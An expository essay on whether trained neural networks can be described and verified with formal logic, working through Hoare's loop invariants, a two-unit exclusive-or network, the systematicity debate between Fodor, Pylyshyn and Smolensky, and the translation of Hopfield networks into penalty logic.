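# Whether trained neural networks can be analysed with logic

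## What logical analysis requires and what a trained network offers

An artificial neural network is a computing system made of many small numerical units joined by connections of adjustable strength. A training procedure sets those strengths from examples, and the resulting network can recognise images or continue a text although nobody wrote rules for either task. Logical analysis means describing a computing system with statements in a formal language, whose truth depends on the system's states, and deriving consequences from those statements. Computer scientists have analysed ordinary programs this way for more than fifty years. Whether they can do the same for a trained network is an open question, and it helps to start with a program for which the method clearly works.

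### A program, its language and its invariant

The textbook case dates from 1969. Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, took a routine that divides one whole number by another through repeated subtraction. With a for the number to divide and b for the divisor, it runs as follows:

```
r := a;  q := 0
while b ≤ r do
    r := r − b;  q := q + 1
```

To divide a by b, the program starts with remainder r = a and quotient q = 0. As long as r is at least b, a loop subtracts b from r and adds 1 to q. For a = 17 and b = 5, the pair (r, q) passes through (17, 0), (12, 1), (7, 2) and (2, 3). The loop then stops with the correct answer, quotient 3 and remainder 2.

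Running the routine on 17 and 5 doesn't show whether it divides other numbers correctly. Proving that it always does first requires a formal language, which is a set of symbols with exact rules for combining them into sentences. School arithmetic is enough here, with the variables a, b, q and r and the connectives "and", "or", "not" and "if … then". One of its sentences is a = b·q + r.

That string of symbols is neither true nor false until an interpretation connects it to the machine. An interpretation is a rule that gives the symbols values so that every sentence is true or false of a given state. d'Avila Garcez and Odense (2025), in *Neurosymbolic Deep Learning Semantics*, spell this out for propositional logic, the simplest formal language. An interpretation assigns True or False to each atom, a basic sentence with no inner structure, and fixed rules then determine whether each compound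 sentence is true. For example, "A and B" is true exactly when A and B are both true. Arithmetic works in a similar way, with numbers as the values of variables. A programmer doesn't have to supply the interpretation, because the programming language already links the name r to a place in memory. When a is 17, b is 5, q is 1 and r is 12, the sentence a = b·q + r is true. Each sentence therefore picks out the set of states in which it is true, and Furia, Meyer and Velder (2012), in *Loop invariants*, treat the sentence and the set as equivalent.

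Logic also needs something that stays true while the system runs. The values of r and q change with every pass, but b·q + r equals 17 in all four states above. Furia and colleagues give the exact definition. A sentence is a loop invariant if it meets two conditions:

- Initiation: the opening instructions always produce a state in which the sentence is true.
- Consecution: if the sentence is true and the loop has not reached its exit, one more pass leaves the sentence true.

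Each check on Hoare's division routine takes one line. At the start, r is a and q is 0, so b·q + r = a. Each pass replaces r by r − b and q by q + 1, which leaves the sum unchanged because b·(q + 1) + (r − b) = b·q + r. The equation therefore holds after any number of passes, including in runs that nobody has carried out. The loop ends when its condition b ≤ r fails, so at that point a = b·q + r with r < b, which is what division with remainder means. The proof does not show that the loop ends, and with b = 0 it never does. Hoare stated that his rules describe a program's results only on the assumption that it terminates.

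A sentence can be true at every step of every run and still fail consecution, because consecution also covers states that no run reaches. The sentence b·q ≤ a is an example. In the unreachable state a = 17, b = 5, q = 3 and r = 100, both the sentence and the loop condition hold, but one more pass makes q equal to 4 and the sentence false. Checking a single pass therefore cannot establish that b·q ≤ a is always true. One has to derive it from the stronger sentence a = b·q + r, together with the fact that r is never negative.

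Finding the stronger sentence is the hard part, and traditionally a human does it. Furia and colleagues studied 21 algorithms and found that the invariants follow a set of standard patterns, most of which generalise the postcondition, the statement of what should be true when the program finishes. In division, for example, the postcondition is "a = b·q + r and r < b", and dropping "r < b" leaves the invariant. Filliâtre's *Euclidean division* gives the same routine for the verification tool Why3, with an invariant that the programmer wrote into the code. Someone looking for an invariant therefore already has a language, an interpretation and a written goal.

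### Units, weights and training

A neural network, by contrast, computes with numbers, although its history begins close to logic. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, trace it to a model neuron that McCulloch and Pitts invented in 1943 and could describe in propositional logic, and add that modern practice no longer draws on those origins. A modern unit multiplies each input by a number called a weight, adds up the products and a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed non-linear function to the sum z. The result is the unit's activation. In their worked example the weights are 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9 and the bias is 0.5, so inputs of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.1 give z = 0.87. One common function is the ReLU (rectified linear unit), max(0, z), which leaves positive sums unchanged and turns negative ones into 0, so the activation here would be 0.87. Another is the sigmoid,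 1/(1 + e^−z), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1 and here gives 0.70.

The units are arranged in layers. In a feedforward network, each layer's activations are passed forward to the next layer and never back, while a recurrent network contains cycles. The layers between input and output are called hidden layers. Without the non-linear function, they would not let the network compute anything more, because two linear layers are equivalent to a single linear layer with different weights.

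Training begins with small random weights and a set of examples with known answers. A loss function measures how far the output lies from the right answer. For a yes-or-no task, with y for the right answer and ŷ for the probability that the network outputs, a usual choice is

loss = −[ y·log ŷ + (1 − y)·log(1 − ŷ) ].

If the sigmoid unit above outputs 0.70, the loss is about 0.35 when the right answer is 1 and about 1.22 when it is 0. Gradient descent calculates how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, then moves the weight in the direction that lowers the loss. For a single sigmoid unit, the rate of change is (ŷ − y) times the input on that connection. For the first weight, with right answer 1, this is (0.70 − 1)·0.5 = −0.15. A slightly larger weight would therefore lower the loss, so gradient descent raises the weight. In a network with several layers, the backpropagation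 algorithm does the same calculation backwards from the output to the early weights.

Training repeats this step many times. The procedure never names a unit or checks whether a hidden activation stands for anything.

### Network A: exclusive-or with two hidden units

Exclusive-or is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true. It is famous because a single threshold unit cannot compute it, as Minsky and Papert proved in 1969. Such a unit switches on when w₁·x + w₂·y + b is greater than 0. To compute exclusive-or, it must stay off at (0, 0), so b ≤ 0, and off at (1, 1), so w₁ + w₂ + b ≤ 0. It must switch on at (1, 0) and (0, 1), so w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. Adding the two "off" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b ≤ 0, but adding the two "on" conditions gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, so no values of w₁, w₂ and b satisfy all four conditions.

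A hidden layer removes the obstacle. Jurafsky and Martin, who follow an earlier textbook by Goodfellow and colleagues, give weights for a network with two hidden ReLU units, which will serve as network A:

h₁ = ReLU(x + y)
h₂ = ReLU(x + y − 1)
output = h₁ − 2·h₂

(Their version puts the output through one more ReLU, which makes no difference on the four inputs.)

| x | y | h₁ | h₂ | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
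| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The column for h₂ is the truth table of AND, so the label "x and y" is correct for that unit in all four rows.

The unit h₁ can't be read this way, because it takes the value 2 in the last row. Dividing everything by 2 would not help, because the unit would still have three different values and there are only two truth values. If we read every positive activation as True, h₁ becomes OR and the whole network becomes "x or y, and not both", which is a correct definition of exclusive-or. But this reading ignores the difference between 1 and 2, and the output depends on that difference. With 1 in place of 2 in the last row, the output is 1 − 2 = −1, which is not a truth value. In the textbook version, the extra ReLU turns the −1 into 0, so the output is still correct after the same replacement. Whether "OR"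 is a fair description of h₁ therefore depends on what later parts of the network do with its value.

The alternative is to read h₁ as the number of inputs that are on instead of as a truth value. This reading is exact in all four rows, but it requires moving from propositional logic to a language that can count. Some logicians would not consider this much of a drawback. In *What logic represents*, an essay on how formal languages relate to the things they describe, van Benthem sees no obvious priority for logic over arithmetic in the way people reason.

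The table depends on a decision to treat 1 as True and 0 as False and to ignore all other inputs. Network A is an exclusive-or network only under that decision, since it accepts any numbers. It outputs 1 at x = y = 0.5, and −1 at x = 2, y = 1. Jurafsky and Martin note that the weights are also stipulated here, whereas in real cases training finds them. Other weights produce the same four outputs, and in some cases the hidden units compute different things.

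### Stable states, solutions and three kinds of invariant

When people say that a network "settles" or "converges", they may mean either of two processes. One happens in the activations of a recurrent network, where the units keep updating one another. In an example from d'Avila Garcez and Odense, a four-unit network moves from (1, 0, 0, 0) to (1, 0, 0, 1), then to (1, 0, 1, 1), and stays there. That last pattern is a stable state, which the network does not leave by its own dynamics. Not every network can reach one. Another of their examples, with two units, alternates between (1, 1) and (0, 0) forever.

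The other process, training, changes the weights. A solution is a setting of the weights, reached by training, at which the network performs its task. If training arrived at the weights of network A, they would be a solution, but network A would still have no stable state, because activity passes through it only once. Solutions and stable states are easy to confuse because both can be low points of a function. In a Hopfield network, a well-known recurrent design, the stable states are low points of an energy function of the activations, while training adjusts the weights to reach a low point of the loss, which is a function of the weights.

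"Invariant" is a worse case, with three meanings that matter here. Hoare's sentence a = b·q + r is a run-time invariant, a property that holds on every run of a system or at every step of a run. Network A also has such properties. For example, h₂ never exceeds h₁, for any input. Furia and colleagues mention a geometrical version for systems that move through a space of states, which is a region that no trajectory leaves once it is inside. A stable state is the smallest such region, a single point.

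A symmetry is a change to the input or the weights that leaves the output unchanged. Swapping x and y is a symmetry of network A. So is doubling the weights and the bias that feed h₂ while halving the weight that leads out of it. h₂ then takes the values 0 and 2, but every output stays the same. Symmetries can look very simple in logical notation. d'Avila Garcez and Odense write one down for image recognition: for every image x, if cat(x) then cat(shift(x)), where "shift" moves the objects in the picture sideways. Convolutional networks, which are designed for image processing with this property in mind, mostly satisfy the sentence only approximately. Nearly all of the difficulty is in the sentence's interpretation, and d'Avila Garcez and Odense concede that defining "shift" explicitly would be extremely difficult.

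A shared invariant is a property common to all the networks that solve a given task. For instance, every ReLU network that computes exclusive-or has at least one ReLU unit between its input and its output. Establishing this requires reasoning about the task, because inspecting network A alone could not reveal what all solutions share. Although h₂ computes AND on every run of network A over the four inputs, this implies nothing about other solutions.

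### Languages come paired with notions of sameness

Logicians also use symmetries to guide their choice of language. The idea comes from Felix Klein, who proposed in 1872 to characterise each kind of geometry by the transformations it disregards. Euclidean geometry treats a figure as the same after it is moved, turned or reflected, so it can describe lengths and angles. Topology also disregards stretching and bending, so it cannot describe lengths, but it can still describe properties such as whether a curve is closed.

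van Benthem applies this to formal languages. Once it is fixed which changes leave "the same structure", some properties survive all of those changes, and a suitable language is one that expresses them. The match has an easy half and a hard half. The easy half is that no sentence of the language should change its truth value under a permitted change. The hard half, which logicians call expressive completeness, is that the language should be able to define every property that survives. Alfred Tarski had taken the idea to its extreme in a 1966 lecture, *What Are Logical Notions?*. If every reshuffling of the individuals in the world counts as no change, very few notions survive, and Tarski proposed that these are the logical ones.

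Coarser notions of sameness go with less expressive languages. For example, one machine might have a single state that loops back to itself, while another alternates forever between two states, with all three states having the same outward features. Isomorphism, the strict standard, requires a one-to-one match between states, so the machines count as different. Bisimulation requires only that each step of either machine has a matching step in the other, so they count as the same. Modal logic, which describes what is possible or necessary after a step, goes with bisimulation and cannot express "there are exactly two states", whereas a language that goes with isomorphism can.

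The four inputs of network A illustrate this pairing. If all four count as different, there are 16 possible properties of an input, one for each way of choosing rows from the table, and "and", "or" and "not" are enough to define them all. If swapping x and y counts as no change, the rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) merge, 8 properties remain, and the natural vocabulary becomes "none", "exactly one" and "both". Exclusive-or is "exactly one". Jurafsky and Martin point out that the hidden layer also merges these two rows, sending both to the point h₁ = 1, h₂ = 0. The value 2 is therefore what one would expect in a language that fits this symmetry, although it is awkward as a truth value.

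For whole networks, it is much less settled which ones should count as the same. If two networks count as the same whenever they agree on the four inputs, we can only make statements about the truth table, and "h₂ computes AND" cannot be expressed. If only networks with identical weights count as the same, we can describe every weight separately, including details that make no difference. An intermediate option could ignore the order of the hidden units, which would allow "some hidden unit computes AND" but not "the second hidden unit computes AND". Van Benthem holds that no level of detail is right in general, and that whether a level is adequate depends on the purpose of the description. This is sensible advice for logicians designing a language for a known purpose, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know which distinctions matter inside a given network.

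### The challenge

Hoare claimed that all properties of a program can, in principle, be deduced from its text. A trained network is a program in this sense, since its weights and rules of arithmetic form a finite text that determines its output for every input. *Query Languages for Machine-Learning Models* (Grohe, 2026) treats a network as a graph with numbers attached and studies two logics for querying it, one of which is first-order logic (the logic of "all" and "some") with summation added. But this language comes from outside the network, and it describes only graphs and numbers. Proving in it that h₁ equals 2 on some input does not yet establish anything about what the 2 stands for.

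Logical analysis also requires a principled mapping between a network's numbers and logical statements. D'Avila Garcez and Odense warn that without one, every network represents all possible logical knowledge, so it is worthless to claim that a particular network represents something. Van Benthem has the same worry about formal models in general. He argues that an ad hoc arrangement can always make one sentence and one formula agree, and that the test is whether the agreement extends to a whole family of them. After presenting his work at the Logica 2018 conference, Hornischer wrote that there was still no general framework or language for reasoning about the behaviour of neural networks, and offered a first sketch of one. In late 2025, d'Avila Garcez and Odense still found no general conditions under which a logical encoding fits both the network and its data.

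Nobody defined a language that gives the network's activity meaning. The 2 in h₁ is only a number until someone proposes that it counts inputs and finds a way to test the proposal. Hoare could take his invariant from a goal he had written down himself, but a trained network comes with weights and a record of its loss on examples, and neither identifies an invariant.

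## From whether logic is needed to whether it is possible

The best-known dispute over logic and neural networks began with the question of whether a thinking system must contain symbols and rules. In reply, one defender of networks argued in 1988 that logical descriptions of a network are only approximately true, which is also a claim about how far logical analysis can go.

### The argument from systematicity

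Connectionism is the programme of modelling the mind with neural networks. On the rival Classical view, thinking consists of operations on symbols, as in a conventional computer. In their 1988 critique *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, Fodor and Pylyshyn point out that both sides believe in representations. In a connectionist model, a unit's label gives the content of the network's state when that unit is active. The two sides disagree about whether representations have parts. Classicists hold that they do, much as a sentence contains words.

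Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument starts from the observation that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They call this systematicity, and they contrast it with learning a language from a phrase book, where a tourist can memorise one sentence without learning how to say another. Grammar explains why native speakers differ from the tourist. If "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases and "loves" is a transitive verb, then the pattern "noun phrase, verb, noun phrase" yields four sentences. Fodor and Pylyshyn apply the same explanation to thought. They argue that anyone who can think one of the two thoughts about John and the girl can think the other because the representations of both consist of the same parts in a different arrangement. They conclude that there is a language of thought, and that the mind is not a connectionist network.

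One of their footnotes describes this difficulty for a network that represents the first thought by switching on three units, labelled "John-agent", "loves" and "the-girl-patient". The units "John-agent" and "John-patient" would have nothing in common except a word in their labels, so a network could easily have one without the other. The structure is only in the modeller's English labels. A similar problem came up with the label "OR" on the hidden unit h₁ of network A.

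Fodor and Pylyshyn also had an older argument, which assumes that people can in principle understand an unlimited number of sentences. Leading connectionists rejected that idealisation, and the argument from systematicity does not need it. But this argument is still an inference to the best explanation, and Fodor and Pylyshyn rest it partly on the remark that no other explanation seems to be available. It also does not rule out all networks. Both camps agreed that one can build a Classical machine out of simple network units. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought such a network would merely implement the Classical architecture, so on their view some networks would have a symbolic description.

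### Smolensky's reply: approximately true

*On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988) treats a network as a continuous dynamical system, meaning that its state changes smoothly according to numerical equations. The system's variables stand for features finer than the concepts people consciously use. Smolensky argues that the right level of analysis is between neurons and symbols, and he calls it subsymbolic. In his view, logical inference and rule-following describe approximately what the network does on a coarse scale, but they are not necessarily useful for building detailed formal models. Exact and complete theories require the subsymbolic level. John McCarthy, a founder of logic-based AI, picked out this point in his *Notes on Proper Treatment of Connectionism (PTC)*.

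Smolensky also answered the charge about missing parts. He held that Fodor and Pylyshyn had overlooked distributed representations, in which a thought is a pattern over many units. A toy version fits into four units. Let John be the pair (1, 1) and the girl (1, −1), and let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of beloved (1, −1). To put a person in a role, multiply each number of the person by each number of the role, which gives four products. Then add the results for the two people:

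John loves the girl: (1, 1, 1, 1) + (1, −1, −1, 1) = (2, 0, 0, 2)
The girl loves John: (1, 1, −1, −1) + (1, −1, 1, −1) = (2, 0, 0, −2)

No unit stands for John, and three of the four activations are the same in both thoughts. Yet anyone who knows the scheme can recover the lover from the four numbers (a, b, c, d) by computing ((a + b)/2, (c + d)/2). The result is (1, 1) for the first thought, which represents John, and (1, −1) for the second, which represents the girl. Replacing the plus signs with minus signs gives the beloved.

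Fodor and his allies were not persuaded and replied with a dilemma. If the network's own processes respond to the parts, it implements a Classical system after all, and if they do not, systematicity remains unexplained. In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997), Fodor still argued that vectors which encode Classical structures do not solve the problem. The toy example shows why the disagreement is hard to settle from outside. An observer with the right formula can extract the lover, but that does not show that any later layer does. Under the definition used here, a pattern represents something only if it carries the information and the network uses it.

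The word "approximately" is the more troublesome part of Smolensky's reply for logical analysis. Hoare's proof works because each pass preserves the invariant exactly. Suppose a symbolic rule about a network is right in 99% of steps, and errors at different steps are independent. The chance that a chain of 100 steps contains no error is then 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The rule would still describe a single step well, but it would be unreliable in a long derivation. So anyone who accepts Smolensky's view needs to know how large the error is, on which inputs it occurs and whether it accumulates. These questions concern whether logical analysis is possible, and they arise even if nobody thinks the network needs logic to work.

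However, the reply concerns only descriptions in terms of everyday concepts. Smolensky questions whether statements about cats, lovers or legal moves can be exact. His view is compatible with exact statements in the language of arithmetic, such as "h₂ never exceeds h₁", which is true of network A.

### Success without symbols

The claim that intelligent systems need explicit logic lost support for practical reasons. Hornischer and Icard (2025) trace the separation of logic and AI to the 1990s, when researchers realised that fairly shallow statistical methods could support many applications, apparently without sophisticated logical tools. Deep learning separated the two further. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of purely neural AI, recounts in Noema that by 2015 Yann LeCun, Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton were calling for rule-based symbol manipulation to be replaced with operations on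 large vectors.

Hinton has been the bluntest of the three. An early version of *On the relevance of logic for AI*, a defence of logic by Belle, a researcher at Edinburgh, collects Hinton's remarks. Hinton compared work on symbols to funding research on gasoline engines, and said in 2020 that "Deep learning is going to be able to do everything." In a 2023 interview he argued that crows solve puzzles without language, by changing the strengths of connections between neurons, so an artificial network must be able to learn complicated things in the same way. Belle adds that Hinton's position seems to have changed over the years, and that it is hard to tell what mixture of symbols and learning he favours.

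Hinton's crow example is a good argument against the view that learning requires hand-written rules, but a weaker one against Fodor and Pylyshyn, who had already considered animals without language. They were prepared to bet that an animal able to learn to choose the picture with the square larger than the triangle could also learn to choose the one with the triangle larger than the square. On their account, a crow also has structured representations, which its brain implements through changing connections. Hinton describes how learning works, which leaves open whether a symbolic description fits the result.

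Belle gives Hinton a different reply. Artificial networks resemble brains only loosely, and nobody fully understands how a bird's neurons are wired, so the crow's success is weak evidence about what an artificial network must be like. He adds that advocates of symbolic AI never explicitly claimed that there are symbols in the mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn did argue exactly that, although they were writing about minds and not about how to build AI. Belle's most useful point is that one cannot test for a capability, such as deduction, without first defining it. Testing even a purely neural reasoner therefore requires a standard of correct reasoning, and logic supplies one.

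The published version argues that critics have too narrow an idea of logic. Belle points to fuzzy logics, which give sentences degrees of truth between 0 and 1. If A has the value 0.6 and B has 0.4, "A and B" can take the smaller value, 0.4. Other formalisms combine logical connectives with probabilities or with arithmetic on real numbers. This removes the objection that logic cannot handle continuous quantities, but interpretation is still a problem, because a unit's activation of 0.7 may represent the degree to which something is a cat, or some quantity for which nobody has a word.

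### What happens when researchers add symbols

One way to try to avoid the problem is to build symbols into networks from the start, which is one branch of neuro-symbolic AI. Lappin's 2025 review, *Neuro-symbolic Models in AI*, distinguishes two designs. An injective model puts symbolic structure inside the network or its training data. A federative model keeps the network and a reasoning program separate and passes information between them.

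Lappin finds little benefit from injection. When researchers built grammatical trees into the language models BERT and RoBERTa, accuracy on most of the test tasks rose by only 1% to 2%. In a network that outlines aneurysms in brain images, adding hand-made features raised the overlap between the predicted and the true region from 0.916 to 0.968. Lappin counts this among the small gains, though it removes about 60% of the remaining mismatch. Federative models did better. In one, a network labelled the features of images and a separate program learned rules from the labels. This model beat purely neural systems on tasks such as recognising valid sudoku grids, and it needed far less training data. In another, the language model GPT-4o did much better on hard optimisation problems when it could pass them to a specialised solver. The same arrangement did not work well with Llama 3.1 70B, the only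 other language model in the experiment. Lappin calls his overall conclusion a conjecture.

Lappin suggests that injection may disappoint because networks and symbolic systems represent regularities differently, so a network cannot easily absorb symbolic components. If so, the prospects for logical analysis would be worse. But the results also fit nearly the opposite explanation. If a language model has already learned something equivalent to grammatical trees from its training text, adding the trees will not help much. He reports that the gains tend to shrink as the purely neural systems receive more data, as one would expect if they were learning the structure for themselves. The two explanations cannot be distinguished by accuracy scores alone, so researchers have to examine the inside of the network.

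### What people now want from logic

Those who still want logic increasingly want it for understanding and checking networks that already work. In the summer of 2024, van Benthem, Hornischer, Icard, Balder ten Cate, Frank van Harmelen and Sara Magliacane ran a project in Amsterdam to map the relations between logic and AI after deep learning. Its website, the Institute for Advanced Study's *Logic and AI* (2024), carries the motto "Structure amidst the detail?" The announcement of the project's July workshop, the Institute for Advanced Studies' *Logic and AI* (2024), concedes that logic plays almost no role in modern AI, but argues that AI now struggles with explanation, interpretation and verification, where logic has historically excelled. It asks whether and how logic can help. The programme covered what different kinds of network can express, combinations of networks with symbolic systems,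 and causality. Hornischer and Icard's account of the project gives causal explanation as an example of how logic can be used, because it can guide the search for large-scale descriptions of a system.

Belle's case has moved in a similar direction. Part of it rests on the mistakes of language models, but such evidence quickly goes out of date, and his examples include o1, a model from 2024. His more durable reason for expecting logical analysis to survive is that many of the properties people want from AI systems are themselves logical. "Small changes to the image never change the diagnosis" is a statement about all inputs of a certain kind, so no finite list of successful tests proves it. Silver and Mitchell, in *The Roles of Symbols in Neural-based AI*, go further in giving up the old claim that logic is needed. They hold that symbols will remain critical for characterising the subsymbolic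 processes that make up thought, but deny that symbols are the building blocks of thought.

D'Avila Garcez and Odense state the ambition most directly. They say that deep learning lacks a semantics, an account of what its states mean, and that logic can supply one. They seem right that this account is missing. Whether logic can supply it is harder to say, because a given network may not have a structure from which to derive an explanation or a guarantee, however much we want one. The demand for logic as a means of explanation therefore raises Smolensky's problem again, more urgently.

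### Existence, faithfulness and cost

Whether logical analysis is possible depends on three questions. Does a logical description of the network exist? Does it accurately describe what happens inside the network, and is it the only description that does? Can people find and use it with an acceptable amount of effort?

A formula can match a network's outputs without being faithful to how the network computes them. For exclusive-or, the formula "(x and not y) or (y and not x)" gives the right output on all four rows of network A, but the network does not compute its output this way. "x and not y" is true at (1, 0) and false at (0, 1), but the hidden layer merges these two rows, so the network cannot evaluate this half of the formula after that layer. Even a faithful description may not be unique, since researchers have found small networks for which many different explanations pass the same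 tests.

The answer to the third question can be no even when we have a faithful description. Network units can perform any computation that a digital circuit can, so an engineer could build a network that multiplies two whole numbers x and y, both greater than 1, and outputs 1 exactly when the product is some fixed number N. "The output is 1 if and only if x·y = N" is then an exact description, and it is faithful because the engineer built the network to multiply. For N = 15, the inputs that produce a 1 are 3 and 5, in either order. If N is the product of two well-chosen primes with 300 digits each, the description still determines which inputs produce a 1, but no publicly known method would let an ordinary computer find them in a reasonable time.

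Real networks are rarely as extreme as this one, but the computation required is a practical obstacle for them too. *Logic and Neural Networks* (Belle, Benedikt and colleagues, 2025), the report of a week-long seminar with 38 researchers, says that existing methods for proving properties of networks do not scale to the very deep ones in common use. Finding descriptions is also difficult, because most methods for extracting rules look for instances of patterns that the researcher has fixed in advance, and the report notes that the results are sensitive to how the researcher words those patterns.

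Much of the disagreement comes from people answering different questions. Belle considers a wider range of logics, which makes it more likely that a logical description of a network exists. Smolensky can accept that and still doubt that any description in familiar concepts is fully faithful. A verification researcher may set both questions aside, state the property directly in terms of inputs and outputs, and worry only about how much computation the proof takes.

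### From "nobody put logic in" to "nobody can read logic out"

A trained network can follow rules that we can find, even though training does not write rules into it. Suppose a single threshold unit is trained on the four rows of the truth table for "and" until it switches on only at (1, 1). Its weights must then satisfy b ≤ 0, w₁ + b ≤ 0, w₂ + b ≤ 0 and w₁ + w₂ + b > 0. Any weights that meet these conditions make the unit compute "x and y" exactly, however training arrived at them. Similarly, nobody designed the genetic code, yet biologists have worked out which triplets of DNA letters stand for which amino acids.

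The logic in the first example came in through the labels, since somebody had to compute "and" to write them down. This objection weakens the premise more than the counterexample, because training data can contain logic even when programmers write no rules into the model. Large language models, for example, learn from text by people who used "if", "not" and "therefore" with some care.

A better version of the argument grants that a network could match a logic, but holds that this would be a remarkable coincidence unless somebody had built the network to process symbols. However, training keeps adjusting the weights until the network performs well, so if a task has a logical structure and a network cannot do well without respecting it, a match is no coincidence. Systematicity can then be evidence of a match. If a network handles "John loves the girl" and never fails on "the girl loves John",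 across thousands of names it did not see together in training, it probably does not store each sentence separately. But this supports only the claim that the network has some reusable structure. That structure may be approximate, as Smolensky thought, and many tasks can be done well enough with a collection of shortcuts.

Building logic into a network also does not guarantee that it can be read out. A common technique adds a penalty to the loss whenever the output breaks a logical rule. As Belle and colleagues explain, training then minimises a combination of the penalty and the error on the data, which does not guarantee that the network obeys the rule. Belle and Marcus (2026) strongly advocate such hybrids in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, but they also acknowledge evidence that networks can learn properties other than the ones their designers intended. Knowing whether logic was built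 into a network therefore does little to establish whether it can be read out, and one has to examine the network itself.

Such an examination can also succeed too easily if the examiner may use any mapping from activations to statements, as d'Avila Garcez and Odense warned. A useful test needs restrictions on the mapping that some networks could fail to meet. D'Avila Garcez and Odense try to state such restrictions in their framework, where a network's stable states are read as assignments of truth values.

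## Stable states of a network read as logical interpretations

One of the oldest ways to connect a recurrent network to logic is to treat each of its stable states as a situation in which formulas are true or false. If every unit outputs 0 or 1 and stands for one atom, each stable state corresponds to a row of a truth table.

### Two units that settle on "if and only if"

Consider two units, p and q, each either on (1) or off (0), with the energy function

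E = p + q − 2pq.

The units update one at a time, and each changes its value only if that lowers the energy. This is a Hopfield network with a connection of weight 2 between the units and a bias of −1 on each. Unit p therefore switches on when 2q − 1 is above 0 and off when it is below 0, so it copies q. Unit q copies p in the same way.

| p | q | E | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none, because any switch raises E to 1 |
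| 0 | 1 | 1 | p switches on, or q switches off |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | p switches off, or q switches on |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | none, because any switch raises E to 1 |

The stable states are (0, 0) and (1, 1). A run that starts at (0, 1) ends in (1, 1) if p updates first and in (0, 0) if q does. The formula "p if and only if q" describes the set of stable states, because it is true in exactly these two. Most formulas are true in several rows of a truth table, so the network can have a logical description even though both atoms are true in one stable state and false in the other. The formula "p and q" describes only the state that the run reaches when p updates first.

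A formula of this kind exists for any set of on-off patterns. One can be built by describing each pattern with "and" and "not" and joining the descriptions with "or", which here gives "(p and q) or (not p and not q)". Propositional logic can therefore describe a network's stable states even when there are several. However, the formula may be as long as the list of states, and it describes only the units p and q, whatever they stand for.

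The order of updating matters too. If both units update at once, each takes the other's old value, so a network starting at (0, 1) alternates between (1, 0) and (0, 1) forever. The stable states are the same as before, but some runs never reach them, and an interpretation based on stable states does not cover those runs.

### Translating between formulas and energies

The energy function above comes from the formula by a recipe that works for any propositional formula:

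1. List the cases in which the formula is false, so that no two can hold at once. For "p if and only if q", these are "p and not q" and "q and not p".
2. Write "not p" as 1 − p and "and" as multiplication, and add up the cases. This gives p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) = p + q − 2pq, which is 1 when the formula is false and 0 when it is true.
3. For several sentences, multiply each result by a weight that expresses how much the sentence matters, and add them all up.

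The third step leads to penalty logic, in which an assignment of truth values incurs a penalty for each sentence it violates, and the preferred assignments are those with the lowest total. Preferred assignments exist even when the sentences contradict one another, whereas classical logic would then allow no assignment. D'Avila Garcez and Odense give as a classic example Pinkas's 1995 result that Hopfield networks and penalty logic are equivalent, so networks can also be translated into sentences. *Nonmonotonic Inferences and Neural Networks* (Blutner, 2004) similarly relates Hopfield networks to weighted Poole systems, another formalism for default assumptions.

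When a network is translated into sentences, a positive connection of strength w becomes "both units are on" with penalty w, a negative connection becomes "the units are not both on", and a bias becomes a sentence about one unit. The two-unit network yields "p and q" with penalty 2, "not p" with penalty 1 and "not q" with penalty 1. No assignment satisfies all three. The total penalty is 2 at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and 3 at the other two states, so the same two states have the lowest penalty, by the same margin. The network therefore has two exact descriptions, a single sensible sentence and an inconsistent set of three.

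Every trained Hopfield network has a logical description, because some set of weighted sentences matches whatever weights training produces. But for a fully connected network of 1,000 units, reading the sentences off the weights gives 499,500 about pairs of units and up to 1,000 about single units, which together restate the weight table in another notation. d'Avila Garcez and Odense make the related general point that proving an equivalence does not necessarily provide a usable translation.

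A Hopfield network can also settle in a state that does not have the lowest energy overall, as the preferred states of penalty logic do. It stops at any state whose energy no single switch can lower. Suppose we add the sentence "p" with penalty 0.5 to "p if and only if q" with penalty 1. The energy is now 0 at (1, 1) and 0.5 at (0, 0), but leaving (0, 0) would first raise it to at least 1. A run that starts at (0, 0) therefore stays there, even though "p" is false in that state and (1, 1) satisfies both sentences. To read stable states as models, the assignments that make a set of sentences true, one has to show that the network has no such higher-energy stable states or give it some way to leave them.

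### Logical Boltzmann Machines

One solution is random updating. Tran, Mota and d'Avila Garcez (2025), in *Reasoning in Neurosymbolic AI*, build formulas into a restricted Boltzmann machine, which has one layer of visible units, one layer of hidden units and connections only between the layers. Its units switch on and off at random, with a bias towards lower energy. The design also avoids a difficulty with formulas over three or more atoms. For these, the recipe above can produce products such as xyz, which an ordinary connection cannot represent because it joins only two units.

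The construction first rewrites the formula as a list of alternatives of which at most one can be true. It then adds one hidden unit h for each alternative, with the energy term

−h · (number of true atoms that should be true − number of true atoms that should be false − number of atoms that should be true + ε),

where ε lies between 0 and 1. The bracket equals ε if the alternative holds and is negative otherwise, so switching h on lowers the energy only if the alternative holds. With ε = 0.5, "p if and only if q" needs two hidden units and has the energy

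E = −h₁(p + q − 1.5) − h₂(0.5 − p − q).

When the hidden units are set to minimise E, E is −0.5 at (0, 0) and (1, 1) and 0 at the other two states. Tran and colleagues apply the same construction to "z is the exclusive-or of x and y". It needs four hidden units, and the minimised energy is −0.5 for the four assignments that make the formula true and 0 for the other four. They prove that every propositional formula can be represented by such a machine, though rewriting the formula can take a lot of computation.

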